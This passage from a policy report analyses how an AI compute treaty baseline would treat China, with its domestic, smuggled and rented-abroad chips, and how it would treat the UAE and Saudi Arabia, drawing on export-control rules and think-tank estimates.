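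## China's chips at home, abroad and undeclared

Whether a treaty credits chips to their owners or their users matters a great deal to China but little to the United States as a whole. Chinese companies rent much of their compute abroad, largely on American chips they couldn't easily buy. Many of the chips inside China also got there in breach of American export law, so Beijing would have to decide whether to declare them.

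In *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, a December study from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, Pilz and Khan (2026) project that the United States will have 11 times as much compute as China at the end of 2026. The ratio falls to 8.1 to 1 if they credit compute to the user's home country instead. Chinese companies have access to about 670,000 B300e abroad (1.7 million H100e), roughly a third of their total.

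These figures imply that Chinese companies use about 2 million B300e, of which 1.3 million are in China. Counting chips by user instead of by location therefore raises China's total by about half. The ratio of American to Chinese chips falls by only about a quarter, because American companies also use chips abroad, which raises their total by around 10 percent.

The study also estimates that the five largest developers in the United States have on average 10 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, with an 80 percent interval of 6 to 18. That interval is too wide to show whether this gap is larger than the gap between the two countries.

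Pilz and Khan favor tighter export controls. Parrack (2026) has a different aim but reaches a similar ratio. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* puts the American advantage at about 9 to 1 and argues that this is large enough for the United States to slow down.

### What is inside China

The most detailed public breakdown is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It adds up chips from every source through the end of 2025:

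| Source | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| All chips in China | 1,816,000 | |
| Chips used remotely abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Everything Chinese companies can use | 2,842,000 | 1,800,000–4,800,000 |

The chips in China were about 9 percent of the world's 20 million H100e. Adding the chips abroad brings the share to 14 percent.

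Most of the chips China bought legally were versions that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export rules. After the United States restricted the A100 in October 2022, Nvidia sold China about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, which had slower connections between chips but about the same computing speed as the originals. A year later the United States restricted those too, and Nvidia designed the H20. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before the US government stopped sales in April 2025.

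Those H20s count as only 224,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), although ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 for inference because of its fast memory. If a treaty measured inference capacity and counted each H20 as one H100, China's baseline would rise by almost 1.3 million. China would therefore have a strong reason to object to using H100e as the treaty's unit.

Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e, followed by Alibaba's chip division T-Head with 70,500 and Cambricon with 44,000. These figures probably overstate the performance of Chinese-made chips, because they are based on rated speeds, which ChinaTalk doubts the chips always reach in practice.

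Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a companion article in the same newsletter, instead estimates how many chips Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. The minimum is about 558,000 H100e. Corvino then assumes that the whole fleet does only 20 percent of the work it could, which raises the figure to 2.8 million, almost exactly the total in the table.

The match depends on how heavily the chips are assumed to be used. If the fleet did 40 percent of the work it could, the same method would give only 1.4 million H100e. Together, the two articles make it unlikely that China has, say, 10 million H100e, but they can't establish the total precisely enough for a treaty.

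### How much Huawei can make

Chinese-made chips matter most if the baseline date is later, because no foreign government can stop their sale. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would be equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, nearly as much as all the Chinese-made chips that ChinaTalk counted through 2025. Moving the baseline date from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026 would therefore roughly double the Chinese-made part of China's baseline.

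China's share of the world total would still probably fall. Nvidia is on course to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output will be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the figure is 6 percent.

The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites an even lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, which expects Huawei to make between 62,000 and 160,000 B300e in 2026. That is 157,000 to 405,000 H100e, less than half of Epoch AI's figure. Two American research groups disagree this much about one company's output, so American negotiators could hardly check a Chinese declaration without inspecting the factories.

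The main obstacle for Huawei is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit next to an AI chip's processor. Epoch AI divides the 1.5 million chips by the memory they use:

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese-made | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled Samsung memory and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

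About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of that memory in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

This would affect how well China could maintain its stock under a freeze. If the chips in China total about 2 million H100e and last five years on average, their owners would need to replace 400,000 H100e a year. Huawei's 2026 output is twice that. But 1 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output is only 230,000 H100e, which would not be enough unless Huawei kept making chips with slower memory. China would be safer than a country that has to import every replacement, though its chips might get worse at tasks that need fast memory.

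### Counting smuggled chips

ChinaTalk's figure for smuggled chips may be too low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about 3 percent of the world's compute and a third of the compute in China. At the top of the range, most of the compute in China would be smuggled.

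The estimate combines two kinds of evidence. One is evidence of diversion, meaning chips leaving legitimate supply chains outside China. Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 that allege a total of about 282,000 H100e in diverted or missing chips. It lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its middle estimate is that investigators and reporters detect about a quarter of diverted chips, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent. This method gives about 530,000 H100e.

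The other evidence comes from the resale market inside China. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times each found roughly 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied a range of seller numbers by a range of sales per seller, from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It also allowed for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, who it estimates account for about 18 percent of the chips. The resulting estimate is about 700,000 H100 equivalents.

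The two methods should in principle agree, since smugglers have to divert and deliver every chip. Their results are fairly close, but both rest on loose assumptions. Two cases also account for nine tenths of the documented total. In one, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had imported. Neither case has been proved in court.

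A single new case can change such estimates substantially. After the Supermicro indictment, ChinaTalk raised its estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 H100e to 312,000. ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates are also not fully independent, because both draw on an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank.

### What Chinese officials report

China's government publishes its own figures for national computing power. According to a speech on the National Data Administration's website, the country had 1,590,000 petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.

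Chinese officials have usually reported AI computing power at 16-bit precision. If the official total follows that practice, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, but it would equal only 800,000 if it referred to 8-bit speed.

At 16-bit precision, the official total is close to the outside estimates. ChinaTalk counts about 1.4 million H100e of legally purchased and Chinese-made chips, and adding Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips gives about 2 million. The official figure lies between these totals, so we can't tell from it whether officials count smuggled chips. They may include some because a data center reported its total speed without saying where its chips came from.

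Several other differences could raise or lower the total. ChinaTalk counts chips that manufacturers have sold, including some still in warehouses and some that have burned out, while an official survey may cover only working data centers. The official figure presumably leaves out compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Officials may also include older chips that ChinaTalk ignores, and data center operators sometimes have reasons to exaggerate their capacity.

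Estimates of China's data center capacity vary even more, by a factor of 15 according to Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*. Their own count, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers more than 1,000 facilities with over 24 gigawatts. The same firm expects the United States to have 56 gigawatts at the end of 2026. These totals include data centers that do no AI work. The choice of measure matters because the United States has 2.3 times as much data center power as China but 11 times as much AI compute.

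### Whether to declare smuggled chips

If Beijing declared the smuggled chips, its baseline would rise by nearly half, from 1.4 million H100e to just over 2 million. But Beijing would also be confirming that Chinese companies had obtained hundreds of thousands of chips in breach of American law. If the treaty had a register with serial numbers, like the one in the MIRI draft, American investigators could trace each chip to its first buyer and perhaps find the people who diverted it.

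Admitting that they hold export-controlled chips might embarrass Chinese companies less than their suppliers, since selling those chips isn't illegal in China, according to Epoch AI. But the United States could respond by cutting the companies off from other American technology, so they might hide their chips even if Beijing wanted an honest count.

Hidden chips would escape the treaty's limits, and this would be worth more the deeper the cuts. Suppose China has 1.4 million H100e that it would declare in any case and 660,000 smuggled ones:

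| Treaty rule | China declares everything | China hides the smuggled chips |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 2.06 million | 1.4 million + 0.66 million hidden |
| Every country cuts by half | 1.03 million | 0.7 million + 0.66 million hidden |
| Every country may double | 4.12 million | 2.8 million + 0.66 million hidden |

Under a freeze, China has the same amount of compute whether or not it declares its hidden chips, so it might as well declare them and use them openly. If every country has to cut its compute by half, hiding the chips leaves China with 330,000 H100e more than declaring them would. If the treaty allows growth, declaring them is clearly better.

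The advantage of hiding chips would shrink over time, because hidden chips wear out like any others and their owners could replace them only by smuggling more. After about five years, a country that had hidden its chips before a cut by half would be entitled to 700,000 H100e and have few working chips beyond that, while a country that had declared them would still be entitled to 1.03 million.

For those few years, though, hidden chips would be a serious problem for the other parties, because even 1,000 H100e could quickly pass the MIRI draft's limit on training. Many of the smuggled chips are probably in small groups, which would be less useful for training a large model. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time.

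The United States couldn't easily tell whether a declaration was complete. If China declared 300,000 smuggled H100e, that would fall within Epoch AI's estimated range, but China could still be hiding another 1.3 million.

A treaty could encourage honest declarations by counting every chip a country declares by a certain date toward its baseline, regardless of the chip's origin. This would amount to an amnesty for buyers of smuggled chips. China would get a larger baseline for having evaded the rules, while companies elsewhere that had obeyed them would get nothing extra. American negotiators might prefer to let owners keep declared smuggled chips until they wear out, but not replace them. Chinese owners would then have less reason to declare them.

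### The January rule on H200s

The United States has begun to allow sales to China of the H200, a much better chip than the H20. A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allows case-by-case approval of these sales, with conditions. A testing laboratory independent of the seller must check every shipment before it leaves the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must name any remote users in China and several other countries.

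The rule also limits quantity. The exporter must show that the chips' total computing power won't exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States for use there, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a summary by the American law firm ArentFox Schiff. Computing power is measured in Total Processing Performance, as it was in the AI Diffusion Framework.

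How strict the limit is depends on which American sales count. If Nvidia could count all of its AI chips, the limit would hardly matter. Its American sales would be about 16 million H100e if they made up 72 percent of its expected 2026 output, so China could buy 8 million, four times as much as it had at home at the end of 2025. If only H200s counted, the limit would be far lower, because American customers now mostly buy newer chips. Either way, the US government can still refuse a license.

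Even modest sales of H200s would noticeably raise China's baseline. An H200 has nearly seven times the computing speed of an H20 and, according to the Institute for Progress, exceeds the performance threshold in American export rules almost tenfold. A million H200s would add more compute than all the Chinese-made chips sold through 2025.

No deliveries under the permission had been confirmed by April 2026. ChinaTalk left the H200 out of its count because the orders were still pending and seemed stuck with regulators. It is uncertain how many have arrived since. The Chinese government may be an obstacle as well as the American one, because it restricted imports of the H20 after the United States allowed sales of that chip again in July 2025.

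### Selling chips according to a ratio

Another approach is to base chip sales to China on the size of the American lead. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that the US should stop trying to keep China a chip generation behind and instead use export rules to keep its total compute ahead of China's.

A fixed ratio would be a simple way to do this. If the United States has U units of compute, China has C, and the target ratio is r to 1, then American companies may sell China U/r − C. The figures of Pilz and Khan imply about 37 million H100e in the United States and 3.4 million in China at the end of 2026, which would give the following room for sales:

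| Target ratio | China's total would be | Room for sales |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 1 | 3.4 million H100e | None |
| 10 to 1 | 3.7 million H100e | 0.3 million |
| 8 to 1 | 4.6 million H100e | 1.2 million |
| 5 to 1 | 7.4 million H100e | 4.0 million |

The choice of ratio would matter far more than the formula. Unlike a freeze, the rule would let both countries' stocks grow, because every new data center in the United States would create some room for sales to China. If the American stock doubled while China's own production and smuggling added 1 million H100e, the room for sales at a ratio of 10 to 1 would rise to 3 million H100e.

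A fixed ratio would affect the two countries' positions much as grandfathering with proportional growth would. But the United States would set the ratio alone, could change it at any time, and would accept no limit on its own chips. China could also break the ratio by making more chips than the formula allows, and the United States could respond only by stopping sales.

The formula would give China a reason to understate its holdings, because every chip that American officials know about reduces permitted sales. If 660,000 smuggled H100e were not counted, permitted sales at a ratio of 10 to 1 would rise from 0.3 million to about 1 million. A proportional baseline would give China the opposite incentive, at least while the parties expected to raise the ceiling.

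### Chips that Chinese companies use abroad

American law allows Chinese companies to rent advanced chips that they often can't buy. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they need a license to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to another country. Beijing criticized the guidance, but lawyers told the South China Morning Post that it mainly clarified existing law (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*). Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad already couldn't buy such chips freely.

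Most of the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad seems to be in Southeast Asia. The largest item in ChinaTalk's estimate is a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor, where Oracle supplies ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Alibaba and Tencent also have projects in the region, and Chinese companies use some data centers in the United States, Europe and other parts of Asia.

The total is the least certain part of ChinaTalk's estimate, because the four largest American cloud companies all declined to tell ChinaTalk what share of their compute serves Chinese companies. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that even a modest share of American cloud compute could raise China's AI compute by more than 60 percent. ChinaTalk's figures imply an increase of 56 percent over the chips in China, and Pilz and Khan's imply about 50 percent. These estimates are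 fairly close, but they all rely on guesses about private contracts.

Delays in communication with China seem unlikely to rule out large training runs on these chips, although ChinaTalk argues that they probably do. The chips in a training run communicate mostly with each other, and it would matter little if progress reports from Johor reached a developer in Beijing a fraction of a second late. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

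Crediting chips to users would require a rule about models as well as customers. Bresnick (2026) warns in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services also help Chinese models spread. If an American company downloads a Chinese model and runs it in Texas, the user of the chips is still American, so the chips would add nothing to China's baseline even though they help a Chinese developer gain influence.

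### The November rule on remote access

The US government moved to restrict these rentals in November 2026 with a rule meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips to China (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since November 19, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China.

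"Significant" means a Total Processing Performance above 12 million, or about 760 H100s. The rule adds up the performance of data centers that share work over a network, so a cloud company can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer over several small sites. An operator that bought chips for local customers and later rented them to a Chinese company could also need a license.

Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise they must stop or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable. The bureau is accepting comments until January 19.

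The same rule requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the bureau sees a risk of diversion to China. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt. Oracle could therefore still send chips to Malaysia without a license to serve customers outside China, while a Malaysian cloud company would need a license. This difference would raise the American share of chips in these countries if chips are counted by owner.

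If Chinese companies lost all of their compute abroad, China's total under a baseline by user would fall by a third, and the ratio in the study by Pilz and Khan would rise from 8.1:1 to about 12:1. The real change may be smaller, because some operators will probably get licenses or keep serving Chinese customers anyway. A baseline date before February 17 would still be considerably better for China than one a few months later.

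If the treaty counted chips by location, the rule would change little at first, because the chips in Johor would still count toward Malaysia's total. Malaysia could lose later if operators there couldn't find other customers and stopped expanding.

### Why Beijing might refuse a baseline

China's Commerce Ministry responded to the remote access rule within a day of its announcement in Washington. *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), published by Global Times, a newspaper under the Communist Party, quotes a spokesperson accusing the United States of having "abused export controls" and interfered in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. The warning was probably also a bargaining position. Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures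 over AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that it came days before a meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump.

The ministry was talking about export controls, but its complaint would apply even more strongly to a treaty that granted rights in proportion to current holdings. China has fewer chips than it wants partly because the United States stopped it from buying them. Such a treaty would make the effect of those controls permanent, and by signing it China would consent to a limit it now describes as an abuse.

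Chinese negotiators could point out that their country is much closer to the United States in AI investment than in compute. *Examining China's AI Financing*, by the American research firm Rhodium Group, puts China's AI investment at 15 to 20 percent of the American level. The United States therefore invests 5 to 7 times as much as China but has 11 times as much compute. If Chinese companies could buy chips as freely as American companies do, China's share of compute would probably be closer to its share of investment. Rhodium expects Chinese AI investment to double to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026 and to exceed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027, so Chinese companies can apparently afford many more chips.

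Beijing has sometimes kept foreign chips out itself, which weakens the argument. The H20s it turned away after July 2025 would have raised its baseline. The United States could reply that China chose to protect Huawei's market and shouldn't get credit for chips it didn't want. China could answer that it needs its own industry because Washington keeps changing the rules.

Beijing might also expect its position to improve. Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. Huawei plans to stack layers of processing circuits from 2030, which could make up for its less advanced factories. A permanent freeze would stop China from benefiting from these advances.

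### Why Beijing might accept one

The same forecasts give Beijing a reason to agree to a treaty sooner. Huawei's memory problem should ease, but Nvidia's chips are improving quickly too, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Huawei to catch up this decade. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as it could get at home, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

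China's position seems to be getting worse. If 72 percent of the world's 20 million H100e were in the United States at the end of 2025 and about 2 million were in China, the American lead was around 7 to 1. Pilz and Khan project 11 to 1 a year later. The two figures come from different methods, so the change may be smaller than it looks, but American companies have clearly been adding far more compute than Chinese ones. A freeze would stop the gap from growing, and an early baseline date would probably give China a larger share than a late one.

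A treaty could also protect China from new American export rules. The United States can reduce Chinese companies' compute abroad with 90 days' notice. A right to a fixed amount of compute, and to replace worn-out chips, would be more secure than access that depends on American licenses. China's Commerce Ministry has said it wants to resolve the dispute through consultation.

Beijing's answer would therefore depend on the terms attached to the baseline. It would have good reason to reject a permanent freeze that left export controls in place. It might accept a temporary one if it could first buy enough chips to reach a better ratio, or if it got credit for the compute its companies use abroad. To reach 5 to 1, for example, China would have to buy about 4 million H100e, based on the figures for the end of 2026. Nvidia would want to sell them, but a US government that wants to preserve its lead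 would be giving up more than half of it before the treaty began.

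## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have announced data centers with far more compute than China has today, but as of December 2026 they have very few AI chips running. If a treaty froze holdings now, each would probably have less than 1 percent of the world's compute. Both benefit from the status quo because they have electricity, money and American approval to buy chips, and are free to keep building. A freeze would take away that freedom.

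### What each country has

Estimates for the Gulf vary widely because some count chips that are running and others include sites that companies have only announced. UAE Preferred's *UAE Ranks Second Globally in AI Superpower Rankings* (2025) repeats a ranking that gave the UAE 23.1 million H100e, more than Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world at the end of that year. The same ranking gave the country about 188,000 chips, so each chip would have to be almost 50 times as fast as a B300. The ranking apparently included planned data centers.

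The table separates four amounts. They overlap, so they can't be added together.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Running | At least 7,000 H100e (late 2025) | Some AMD chips, number unknown (September 2026) |
| Approved for export, by number | 114,000 H100e (November 2025) | 89,000 H100e (November 2025) |
| Being built or installed | 380,000 H100e (December 2026) | 68,000 to 170,000 H100e (October 2026) |
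| Announced | 5 gigawatts, about 10 million H100e (May 2025) | Over 6 gigawatts, about 12 million H100e (September 2026) |

The most reliable figure for chips in operation comes from Microsoft, which reported in late 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE. An A100 has a little under a third of an H100's speed, so that is about 6,800 H100e. Microsoft also had licenses to ship GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s, or about 19,000 H100e. If all of those chips have arrived, Microsoft now has about 26,000 H100e in the country.

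In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized larger purchases by G42, the UAE's leading AI company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, or about 89,000 H100e. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two of these processors, so both figures would double if the department meant modules.

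It is unclear how many of these chips have been delivered. G42's share would need about 70 megawatts, and its two main new sites were unfinished for nearly all of 2026, so many of the chips probably aren't running yet.

The larger site is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 leads with American partners. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a first phase of 1 gigawatt and an eventual total of 5 gigawatts. Builders have finished two buildings with 200 megawatts of capacity and are starting to test them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

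In *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, Epoch AI listed no working compute at the site in mid-November. It projects 253,000 H100e once both buildings are running and about 2 million by January 2028, when it expects the site to reach its full gigawatt. Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the other site, in Ajman, has 100 megawatts and is close to delivery. With the same chips, the Ajman site would add about 127,000 H100e.

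There seems to be no public count of the chips running in Saudi Arabia. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that Humain is serving customers with AMD's MI355X chips. Each chip is about as fast as a B300, so even 10,000 of them would equal only about 25,000 H100e.

Humain also plans to install up to 84 megawatts of Nvidia equipment. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports about 27,000 chips, starting with Blackwells in late 2026 and adding the newer Rubins in 2027. That is about 3,100 watts per chip, 1.5 times what a GB300 needs, so many are probably Rubins. If all the chips were B300s, they would equal 68,000 H100e. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for the full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, 84 megawatts would equal about 170,000 H100e.

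Humain is still far from its larger targets. It is working toward more than 6 gigawatts, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an article in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية. Its joint venture with AMD and the network equipment maker Cisco aims for up to 250 megawatts from 2027 and 1 gigawatt by 2030.

Recent loans to Humain are much smaller. In November 2026 Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend it up to $667 million. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) divides the loan into $373 million for power connections that could serve 1 gigawatt and $293 million for chips that would use about 25 megawatts. Based on Epoch AI's estimate, 25 megawatts of computing equipment costs about $650 million, so Humain would need to find more than half of the money elsewhere.

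### What the American licenses require

Since July 10, 2026, some buyers in the UAE haven't needed licenses for AI chips. The new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), keeps the license requirement for the country in general but exempts UAE government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Every end user of the chips must also be one of these recipients. Other state-owned companies don't qualify, although the US government says it will look favorably on license applications involving the Emirati investment company MGX.

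The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027. If they haven't "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep it. The American law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that the rule doesn't define the phrase. The American companies' exemptions have no such expiry date.

G42 removed its Huawei equipment to secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024, and in February 2026 it built monitoring to American specifications into its data centers, according to The Next Web. A binding agreement between G42 and Microsoft also covers physical security, cybersecurity, technology transfer and checks on customers. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that the US government promises continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance".

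Humain's position is weaker because it depends on individual approvals. Saudi Arabia isn't in the favored country group that the UAE has joined (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). The Commerce Department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to its approval of the 35,000 chips but did not specify them in its statement. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) suggests making these requirements public as part of a clear plan for exports to the Gulf.

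Both countries' access could also change with American politics. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, criticized the July rule over reported concerns that technology might reach China, and over Emirati investment in a Trump crypto company. In the same month a senior Commerce official told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the AI Diffusion Framework. The UAE and Saudi Arabia therefore rely on individual arrangements with Washington instead of a general rule.

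### What a baseline would give them

The next table counts chips by location and assumes a world total of 50 million H100e at the end of 2026. The last row assumes that the treaty also credits the UAE with enough chips to fill the two Abu Dhabi buildings and the Ajman site, and that Humain's 84 megawatts are in addition to its approved chips.

| What the treaty counts | UAE | Share | Saudi Arabia | Share |
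|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running chips | 26,000 | 0.05% | Unknown | Probably under 0.1% |
| Running and approved chips | 114,000 | 0.2% | 89,000 plus AMD chips | About 0.2% |
| Running chips and those for current projects | 406,000 | 0.8% | Up to 259,000 plus AMD chips | About 0.5% |

The UAE's first figure covers only Microsoft's chips, on the assumption that all the licensed ones have arrived. The country must have other chips too, but even the highest total for it is less than a third of what SpaceXAI has at Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

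Counting approved chips would have been fairly simple in 2025, when approvals specified quantities. It would be hard now, because the July rule doesn't limit how many chips an exempt company may import. G42 could claim permission to import a million. Reported export agreements suggest that G42 or Oracle can buy about 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year, according to Epoch AI, but a treaty would need better evidence than press reports. It would probably have to count signed orders with delivery dates, and perhaps require a deposit to discourage companies from placing orders just to raise their baseline.

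Other countries would claim their orders too, which would raise the world total and reduce everyone's share. The UAE's share would still grow substantially, because its own total would rise almost sixteenfold between the first and last rows. Orders elsewhere would have to reach 730 million H100e to raise the world total by the same factor.

### Why an early date costs fast builders so much

If a country's compute grows by a factor of g while the world's grows by a factor of w, its share changes by a factor of g / w. Moving the baseline date earlier therefore doesn't reduce the share of a country whose compute grows as fast as the world's, but a country that is just starting to build loses nearly all of its share.

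Suppose the UAE has 26,000 H100e at the end of 2026 and the full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi is running by January 2028, as Epoch AI projects. The UAE's total would then be about 2.05 million, or 79 times as much. If 2.5 times as many chips are added worldwide in 2027 as in 2026, the world's stock would grow from 50 million to about 132 million, or 2.6 times as much. Waiting a year would therefore raise the UAE's share about thirtyfold, from 0.05 percent to about 1.6 percent. Even if all of G42's approved chips were already running at the end of 2026, the UAE's share would rise almost sevenfold. The American share would probably change by a few percentage points at most.

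The 2028 projection may be too optimistic. Epoch AI's latest satellite image of the campus dates from November 2025, before the United States and Israel began attacking Iran in February 2026. Iran later named the campus as a target. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, cites a Reuters report that the UAE now plans a network of smaller, hardened sites instead of one ten-square-mile campus. Work on the next phase is starting, but the redesign could easily delay it. The UAE would need a later baseline date the longer the delay lasted.

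An early date would also leave both countries with expensive infrastructure and few chips to put in it. Epoch AI estimates that land, buildings and power cost $12 billion per gigawatt, which would put the two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi at around $2.4 billion without chips. Humain could end up with grid connections for 40 times as much equipment as its new chip loan covers.

### Whose chips they would be

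Much of the compute in the UAE might not count as Emirati. Epoch AI thinks that G42 probably owns the chips planned for the first two Abu Dhabi buildings, and that OpenAI will use them. Microsoft owns its chips in the country and uses them to run models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, for customers there. The results for these two holdings, leaving out Ajman, would be:

| Counting rule | Abu Dhabi buildings (253,000 H100e) | Microsoft's chips (26,000 H100e) | UAE total |
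|---|---|---|---|
| By location | UAE | UAE | 279,000 |
| By owner, if G42 stays Emirati | UAE | United States | 253,000 |
| By owner, if G42 becomes American | United States | United States | 0 |
| By user | United States | Mostly United States | Close to 0 |

G42's executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies so that G42 can keep its access to chips after April 2027, according to The Next Web, which cites Bloomberg. Such a sale would secure G42's supply, but the UAE could lose its whole baseline if the treaty counted chips by owner. The Emirati government would then want chips counted by location, or a rule that credits shared ownership in proportion to each side's stake. If American investors held 51 percent, the second rule would leave the UAE with about 124,000 of the 253,000 H100e.

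Counting chips by owner could help the UAE with chips held abroad. G42 has promised to match in the United States the data centers it builds at home, according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. If G42 stays Emirati and owns the chips in its American data centers, those chips would add to the UAE's baseline.

Saudi Arabia faces a milder version of the same problem. About 50 of Humain's planned 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Counting chips by user would therefore leave Saudi Arabia with only about 40 percent of that capacity. Humain's first customer at its planned Neom campus, the Amsterdam-based cloud company Nebius, is also foreign, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

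### Do the Gulf states benefit from the status quo?

The UAE and Saudi Arabia would be worse off under a freeze than under the status quo, if the status quo means that rich countries with spare power can keep buying American chips. The UAE narrowly came first in the Carnegie study's ranking because it is such a country. Under a freeze, chips would be scarce rather than electricity and building sites, so the Gulf's main advantages would lose much of their value.

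Money would help more if the treaty let holders sell their rights. The Emirati and Saudi governments could then buy rights that the baseline hadn't given them, though these might be expensive. If a limit raised the rent on each H100e by a dollar an hour, as in the earlier example of a cloud company, the rights to 2 million H100e would cost about $14 billion a year. The UAE could probably afford that, but it would be paying American companies for the right to add computing capacity, which it can do today without their permission as long as Washington allows the chip exports.

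The two governments might still earn money by hosting other owners' chips. If the treaty gave the right to hold chips to their owners and let them put the chips anywhere, Microsoft or Oracle might install replacement chips in the Gulf because power is available sooner there. If countries held that right instead, those companies would have to stay within the small Emirati and Saudi baselines. So the UAE might do better under a count by owner than the number of chips it owns suggests, particularly once its data centers are ready.

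### What would win their consent

Belfield expected in 2024 that the UAE and Saudi Arabia might resent limits on their access to chips. G42's concessions since then suggest the two countries would accept quite intrusive conditions in return for a reliable supply. They would have much less reason to accept a treaty that required inspections and cut off the supply.

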